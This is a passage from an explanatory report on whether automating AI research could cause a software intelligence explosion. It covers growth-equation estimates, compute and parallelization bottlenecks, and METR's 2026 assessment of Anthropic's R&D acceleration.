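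Estimates for other kinds of software are also spread around 1. Epoch earlier estimated r at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.6 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Chess has some of the best data on output, because there are year-by-year records of how strongly chess programs play.

### Why the true value could be lower or higher

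The most serious problem with these estimates is that past software gains came while compute was also growing rapidly, and some may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large savings when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they train with little. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Researchers with a constant stock of chips would have fewer opportunities to find such improvements, and the true r would then be lower than the historical figures suggest.

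Other gaps in the data may instead make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as further training on particular skills or better tools for the finished system. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures also leave out academic research, although OpenAI's staff use it. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

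Paper counts have a similar problem, but the direction of the error is harder to predict. A count of language papers misses the computer vision research that produced some of the methods language models use. A wider count would include many papers that didn't contribute to language models. The direction of the error depends on whether the omitted research grew faster or slower than the research that Ho and Whitfill counted.

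The equation may also fail when the research workforce grows very quickly. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, while an automated workforce could grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so it implies that an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, when in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

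I find the historical evidence enough to take acceleration seriously, but too weak to predict it with confidence.

Ho and Whitfill think better statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and they propose experiments instead. For instance, a laboratory could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The largest of these tests would need as much compute as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

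### How many researchers could the chips run?

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up after automation, but the size of the automated workforce affects the initial pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands of people.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers working each day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction.

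This estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it had to write ten times as much text to solve the same problem, the workforce would be a tenth of the size. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity for running models to this workforce, leaving none for customers. A model that writes 500,000 tokens in a day also hasn't necessarily done a day's worth of useful research.

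Once such a workforce existed, it could grow quickly. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues expect that even the current pace of efficiency gains would make the workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

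### From r to years of progress

A workforce a thousand times larger wouldn't make research a thousand times faster, and acceleration can't continue forever. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine r with estimates of the initial speed-up and the room left for improvement.

Davidson and Houlden's scenario begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which provides 900 times as much labour. Under a simple version of the growth equation, software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast, because the copies duplicate work and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers imply a speedup of between 10 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to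 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

They estimate r by starting with computer vision and adjusting the figure in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: historical data on computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Systems also improve after their main training | 4 |
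| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The doubling in the first step is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the other steps stayed the same, the final r would be about 1.0 with 1.7 and about 1.5 with 2.5.

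How much to reduce r for fixed experimental compute matters even more. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by a quarter, but in a simple case Ho and Whitfill reduce it by two-thirds, which takes all their own estimates below 1. The same reduction would lower Davidson and Houlden's final r to about 0.5. To reflect such doubts, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

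The remaining estimate is of how much software could improve before reaching fundamental limits. Davidson and Houlden begin with the human brain, which seems to learn a lifetime's knowledge with between a hundredth and a millionth of the computation needed to train their first automated researchers. They then add room for a learner to surpass the brain, since people can't study for thousands of years and spend little of their time on relevant material. Altogether, they estimate that training could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. They admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

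The simulation advances one doubling of software quality at a time. It starts with the recent doubling time of three months, divided by the initial speed-up. Each later doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. Because r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit, even an accelerating run eventually slows down. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges.

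| Progress at recent rates | Chance of it happening within one year | Chance of it happening within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. The years of progress are years of total AI progress, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. Because the simulation holds compute fixed, software has to make six years' worth of its usual progress to equal three years of total progress.

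The three-year result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. At the median speed-up of eight times the usual pace, software would make eight years of progress in a year, or four years of total progress, without any further acceleration. An r somewhat below 1 could therefore still produce a hard takeoff if progress didn't slow too soon. Ten years of progress in one year generally requires both distant limits and an r that stays high until software gets close to them.

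Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years of progress could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superhuman ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. For comparison, GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, came three years before the first version of ChatGPT.

The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32% in a version where AI takes over research gradually. That version starts earlier, when r is higher and the limits are further away. Allowing for the time to train each new system barely changes the results. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, test its safety or consider the legal risks, so their percentages describe how fast a takeoff could go without such delays.

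### More researchers or better ones?

These models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Ord says they describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the objection more concrete. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces r with two measures. Capability returns describe how quickly AI becomes able to do research tasks that only people could do before. Efficiency returns describe how quickly the same chips become able to do more of the tasks that AI has already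 mastered.

Both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same limited supply of computing power has to cover all of it.

Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months, to estimate capability returns. His central estimate is 3.45 for capability returns (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency returns (0.45 to 2.52). Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations, but they leave out any limits from the compute needed for training and experiments.

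Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and published estimates of how fast it is improving differ by a factor of about ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth do.

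## What could keep the speed-up gradual?

The usual growth equation has a single input, research labour. AI research also needs chips for experiments, training data and time for training runs, and people still do some of the work. If any of these stays scarce while the automated workforce grows, progress could slow even with r above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models such shortages as bottlenecks, which reduce how much a better AI system contributes to the next improvement.

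### Compute for experiments

In a software intelligence explosion, a fast-growing research workforce has to test its ideas on a roughly constant stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists this among the strongest objections to such an explosion, because adding researchers might eventually achieve nothing without more compute.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can stand in for compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A restaurant without a dishwasher can hire people to wash up, but a bus company with ten buses gains little from a hundredth driver. AI researchers who are short of chips might choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. But if an idea can only be proven in a test close to full size, extra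 researchers will just lengthen the queue for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures this. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table applies economists' standard formula to a laboratory whose compute stays fixed while its research labour grows. Labour and compute have equal weight, for illustration.

| Growth in research labour | Growth in research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
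|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | just under 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the threshold for acceleration. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If σ equals 1, r must first be reduced by a fraction equal to compute's weight in research, so a weight of two-thirds cuts an r of 1.5 to 0.5, below the threshold. If σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any automation, which they find fairly implausible.

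They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, compute per employee quadruples. If σ is 0, it doesn't change. The same σ applies to the opposite swap, more labour for less compute, which an automated laboratory would have to make.

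Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to these data and got opposite results. The first uses raw compute, and its estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

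The models disagree because AI systems grew so much over the period. If a company's research compute per employee and its largest training run both grow 100-fold, each employee has 100 times as much to work with by the raw-compute measure, but only the same number of experiments as before by the experiments measure. In the real data, compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of it, as they would if it could replace labour. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for experiments instead of switching to more staff.

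Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 according to a press report. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the experiments estimate "could be badly wrong". It also weakens their argument that adding training compute to the raw-compute model shouldn't have changed its answer if the model were right, because their research figures are their training figures divided by three. The raw-compute result is sensitive to how compute is priced. A different pricing method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

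The best reply to the compute objection is that small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and further research might improve these predictions. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain like this doesn't change whether an explosion occurs, so the predictions would have to keep improving to affect that outcome.

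Even if labour and compute are complements, automation could bring a large speed-up before chips become the limit. The twofold cap in the table comes from giving labour half the weight. If researchers were the scarcer input today, so that labour had 90% of the weight, the cap would be tenfold.

### Tasks that only people can do

Human work could also limit the speed-up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with tasks done one after another, and AI can take over all but ten days' worth, which only people can do. However fast the AI works, the project would still take at least those ten days, so it could be at most ten times faster.

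| AI's speed on the tasks it can do | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 100 days | None |
| 10 times as fast | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 10 days | 10 times |

No amount of further progress on the 90% can get the project below ten days.

A tenfold cap rules out endless acceleration, but it doesn't make takeoff soft. If AI progress also sped up tenfold, three years of advances would arrive in less than four months. Tasks that only people can do would have to make up a third of the work to hold progress to three times its earlier pace.

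The cap also rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. It is 20-fold if people still do 5% of the work and 100-fold if they do 1%. In Tadepalli's model, each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 1%, a tenfold improvement in technology reduces the share from 10% to 1%.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same race across a whole economy. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors make growth infinite within six years. This result holds despite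 bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

This is weaker support for a software intelligence explosion than it may seem, because the model also includes hardware progress. No one knows whether automation will be "fast enough", either. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the others.

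### Too many researchers to use at once

Even if AI could do every research task, a laboratory with millions of automated researchers would still have to find useful work for all of them at once. The growth equation leaves out this limit.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a limit on how much R&D can be done in parallel to the usual model. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work in parallel.

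He calls such tools "parallelization technology". They include anything that helps a team divide up research and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any moment, these tools limit how much research labour a laboratory can use. If it has 10 million automated researchers but can coordinate only 1 million, the other 9 million contribute nothing until the tools improve.

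What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. The table assumes that r is above 1.

| How quickly the ceiling rises | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the workforce grows | It accelerates as the usual equation predicts |
| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than technology in general | It still accelerates, but less sharply |
| Only fast enough to support steady exponential growth | It may become faster without continuing to accelerate |

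An r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion with fixed inputs, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

Trammell sees two reasons for a ceiling. One is that many steps in a training run or experiment depend on the results of earlier steps. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten this sequence. Researchers also can't avoid it by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers, even if each could only be 0 or 1, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far too many to store in the observable universe.

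The other reason is coordination, since a million researchers help only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. Copies of the same AI system tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

AI systems do have advantages over human teams. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and it can read their code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell thinks this could raise the ceiling a great deal when machines replace human researchers, though perhaps only once. Developers might also vary the copies, or make each one a better researcher instead of adding more. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual evidence for it, especially for its timing, is incomplete.

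Hardly anyone has measured the limit on how much adding AI agents can speed up research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could then see at what group size agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

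### How short can each generation be?

Each round of self-improvement takes a minimum amount of time because some steps have to follow others. The growth equation omits this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, so any gain speeds up the research immediately. In practice, a system helps design its successor, which developers must train and test before it can join the research. The length of this cycle is the generation time, and it limits the speed of self-improvement as the time between generations of neutrons did the speed of Fermi's reactor.

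Ord shows that the generation time determines whether capability can head towards infinity at a finite date. On a graph, such a curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. If each cycle brings a finite improvement, capability can become infinite only after infinitely many cycles. Ord's theorem therefore has two conditions:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a limited period.
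- The improvements must add up to an infinite total.

Generation times that shrink towards zero may not be enough to produce an asymptote. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the improvements are. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the total is finite, and adding the same small amount of capability each time produces an asymptote.

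In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example that Ord discusses. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the work behind those doublings and think twice as fast each time computing speed doubles. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so computing speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4.

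The table compares this with a case where every cycle takes at least three months. This minimum is based on Chan and colleagues' report that training runs can currently take three months or more.

| Doubling | Computing speed afterwards | Months it takes without a floor | Total months | Months it takes with a three-month floor | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times the original | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
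| 2nd | 4 times | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 8 times | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4th | 16 times | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5th | 32 times | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6th | 64 times | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| 9th | 512 times | 0.09 | 47.9 | 3 | 60 |

With the floor, computing speed has no asymptote at the end of year 4. It is 32 times the original and keeps doubling every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. But during year 5 it rises from 32 to 512 times the original. Those four doublings would have taken eight years at the old pace, so growth without an asymptote can still be a hard takeoff. Ord makes the same point with a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so each year brings a decade of progress.

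A longer minimum doubling time would make a bigger difference. If every doubling took at least a year, each year would bring at most two years of progress at the old pace, and takeoff would probably count as soft.

These figures assume every cycle brings the same proportional gain. Later cycles could bring larger gains, because a bigger and better workforce can do more in three months. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the growth equation and find that software quality never becomes infinite. But if r is above 1, it still grows faster than any exponential, and the number of digits needed to write it grows exponentially.

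Ord doubts that developers can shorten every important cycle without limit. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffolding (the software that gives it tools and organises its work) in seconds, but it would probably run out of useful changes if the model inside stayed the same. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as cycles shortened, settle into much faster exponential growth when they stopped shortening, and finally level off.

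Developers may be able to avoid waiting for a full training run by repeatedly training the same model further, or by finding methods that reach a given ability with less training. Chan and colleagues consider both possibilities but know of no direct evidence on how far either could go. Training time made little difference in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, so it may do little to make a takeoff more gradual.

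### Data and the physical world

AI systems have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples that experts wrote for them. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Expert examples may also stop helping once AI surpasses the experts.

Developers have partly replaced these sources with practice. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times, and a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. This method produces as much training material as compute allows, but it needs a quick and reliable way to check answers.

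In much of AI research, an automated researcher can change a training method, run a test and measure whether the model learns faster. The data limit may therefore be weakest in AI research, the field that matters most for the feedback loop. In biology, by contrast, experiments may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and the results are often noisy and expensive to get.

Ord doubts that current methods would overcome this difficulty even with unlimited compute, since performance might level off wherever no program can judge the quality of an answer. He also warns against measures of progress that cover only some abilities. An AI system that could complete tasks of any length would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. A feedback loop could therefore produce AI that is superhuman at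 programming and mathematics well before it is superhuman at everything else. Chan and colleagues think this would give society more time to respond.

Physical delays are also one reason AI's impact could lag behind its capability. New inventions would still need laboratory experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval, while AI research avoids most of these delays as long as it uses existing chips.

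The same delays affect defences against dangerous uses of AI. In computer security, attackers and defenders both work mainly with software, so AI could speed up both. They are less evenly matched in biology. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

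## How strong is the feedback loop in 2026?

AI companies already use their own models for research, so researchers can now measure the feedback loop as well as model it. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team studied internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

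The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It holds this estimate loosely and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The result was unexpected. METR had thought that a clear acceleration would probably need some other input to grow a great deal, because research tends to get harder and has depended on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

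### Twice as fast by what measure?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, to compare AI models. A single benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, and includes models it hasn't released.

METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

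This result depends partly on models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. thezvi acknowledges that, based on released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

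Estimates of the speed-up have grown over the autumn. In September, Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in the system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher still because it included the newest unreleased models.

METR's estimate depends even more on the method than on the choice of models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic would have made 13 months of progress in a year at 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, and almost three years of progress at 2.9.

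One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how fast it was improving. For example, if its models appeared to gain 10 points a year before October 2025 and gained 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would appear to be 1.9 times. If the true earlier rate was 13.5 points, the speed-up would be only 1.4 times. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

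### Is AI the cause?

The most obvious alternative explanation is compute. Anthropic has trained its models with more and more compute, but steady growth can explain only steady progress. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster than before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

The acceleration could still have other causes, such as more staff, better data or a good research idea developed without AI. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

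Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and still less through fully autonomous work. There are some signs that this will change soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

Estimates of how much AI helps each person vary widely:

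| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a METR survey, May 2026 | Change in the value of their own work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| The same participants | Change in their own speed | 3 times |
| Thomas Kwa of METR, July 2026 | Output of Anthropic's researchers, inferred from code | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos | Productivity of its staff | 4 times |
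| Anthropic staff in informal polls, October 2026 | Their own productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 times |

Self-reports of speed are the weakest evidence here. METR (2026) expected those in the survey to overstate the change in value, since a programmer who finishes three times as many tasks may be finishing many that weren't worth doing before. METR gave little weight to the twelvefold figure because staff answered the polls with little effort and faster individuals don't add up to an equally faster company. METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

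Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by starting from a count of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. For example, if coding and other work each had half the weight and could partly replace each other, as in the σ = 1 case for labour and compute, eight times as much code would give √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa tried several standard economic models and found that research more than doubled in all of them.

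Kwa's result holds only if a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025. If half of the new code were padding, useful code would have increased fourfold instead of eightfold, and the 2.8 in the illustration would fall to 2. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the fourfold claim strictly. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up for staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author considers a benefit that large very unlikely.

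These disagreements affect the forecast, because researchers share a limited supply of chips. Two very different companies could both have doubled their research effort:

- In the first, AI has multiplied research labour by 12, but labour is a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5, with equal weights). Research effort has risen 1.85 times. Doubling the labour again would raise it only to 1.92 times, because the ceiling is 2.
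- In the second, AI has multiplied labour by only 4, but labour can replace compute more easily (σ = 1). Research effort has doubled. Doubling the labour again would raise it to 2.8 times, and there is no ceiling.

METR's findings fit the second company better. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

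### When would the loop sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists work out when AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". A company can speed up by using better AI without reaching this point, if it still needs more chips and staff to keep speeding up.

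One model of the feedback loop describes each link by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, by making new ideas easier or harder to find, and indirectly, through the more capable AI models that help with the research.

The second route has two links, so its strength is the product of two elasticities. If better algorithms make models much more capable but the models are no help with research, the product is zero and the loop contributes nothing. Progress accelerates without outside help if the direct effect and the loop through AI add up to more than 1. The numbers in this example are invented:

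| Effect of a 1% rise | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms on further discoveries, directly | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better algorithms on AI capability | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AI capability on further discoveries | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Strength of the loop through AI (the previous two multiplied) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With a total of 0.8, algorithms that are 1% better produce only 0.8% more improvement per year, so the percentage growth rate falls, whereas with a total of 1.1 it rises. Under full automation, the total in the usual growth equation is 1 + λ − β, which Ord calls r, so this is a more general form of the earlier test.

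The general form is useful because researchers can apply it while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) came out. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, but they found ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

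The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty about how much AI helps. Over a ten-point rise in the index, gains of 9% a point multiply research productivity by 2.4, and gains of 15% multiply it by 4. If engineers overstate their own gains, the loop is further from the threshold than estimated. The loop would already have reached the threshold if a fourfold gain over ten points were real. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and acknowledge vast uncertainty in both the data and the model.

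METR's doubling doesn't contradict the September estimate. The threshold describes what would happen if compute and staff stopped growing, while METR measured what happened at a company that was still increasing its training compute. METR also had newer data. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR and METR helped fund the economists' work.

### Better at research, or better at everything?

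Cunningham and colleagues, like Ord, allow for AI that improves much faster at some kinds of work than at others. They distinguish narrow capability, such as skill at finding more efficient algorithms, from broad capability at the tasks that make up most of the economy. AI's skill at finding algorithms could also be so narrow that it covers only some kinds of improvement, and the feedback loop would then stall once AI had exhausted those.

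METR's result is mostly about the narrow kind, because the AECI favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI may have improved less at "messy" tasks, which are hard to define and grade. Choosing a research direction is one of these, and Anthropic finds Claude weakest at it. However, METR notes that the AECI has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

Revenue is a broader measure, because customers pay for work they find useful, whether or not anyone can grade it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can speed up like this even if no company's own growth does. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew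 faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 10 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes. Todd considers it crucial whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue. If it can, the whole industry's growth will have accelerated.

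### How far can outsiders trust the result?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they rest on missing evidence. It concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full data, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence.

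Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable if the methods work. It also means that a company will want to publish less of its evidence for a feedback loop as that evidence gets stronger.

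Companies could share some of the missing numbers without revealing much about their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The division of spending matters for the 80% estimate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI agents that help with research also need chips to run on. If Anthropic gets more help from AI partly by running many more agents, some of the gain comes from buying compute and would stop growing when the spending did.

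Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that the company invited METR in during a year when it was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest flotation ever. Evidence that its models are improving twice as fast could attract investors. It could also attract regulators, and it is awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. McCandlish says the project began earlier in the year and that METR was free to reach its own conclusions. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

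METR itself saw the benchmark scores and the compute data, so the interest isn't enough to dismiss the first measurement. It is still a reason to want a second one, preferably at another company.

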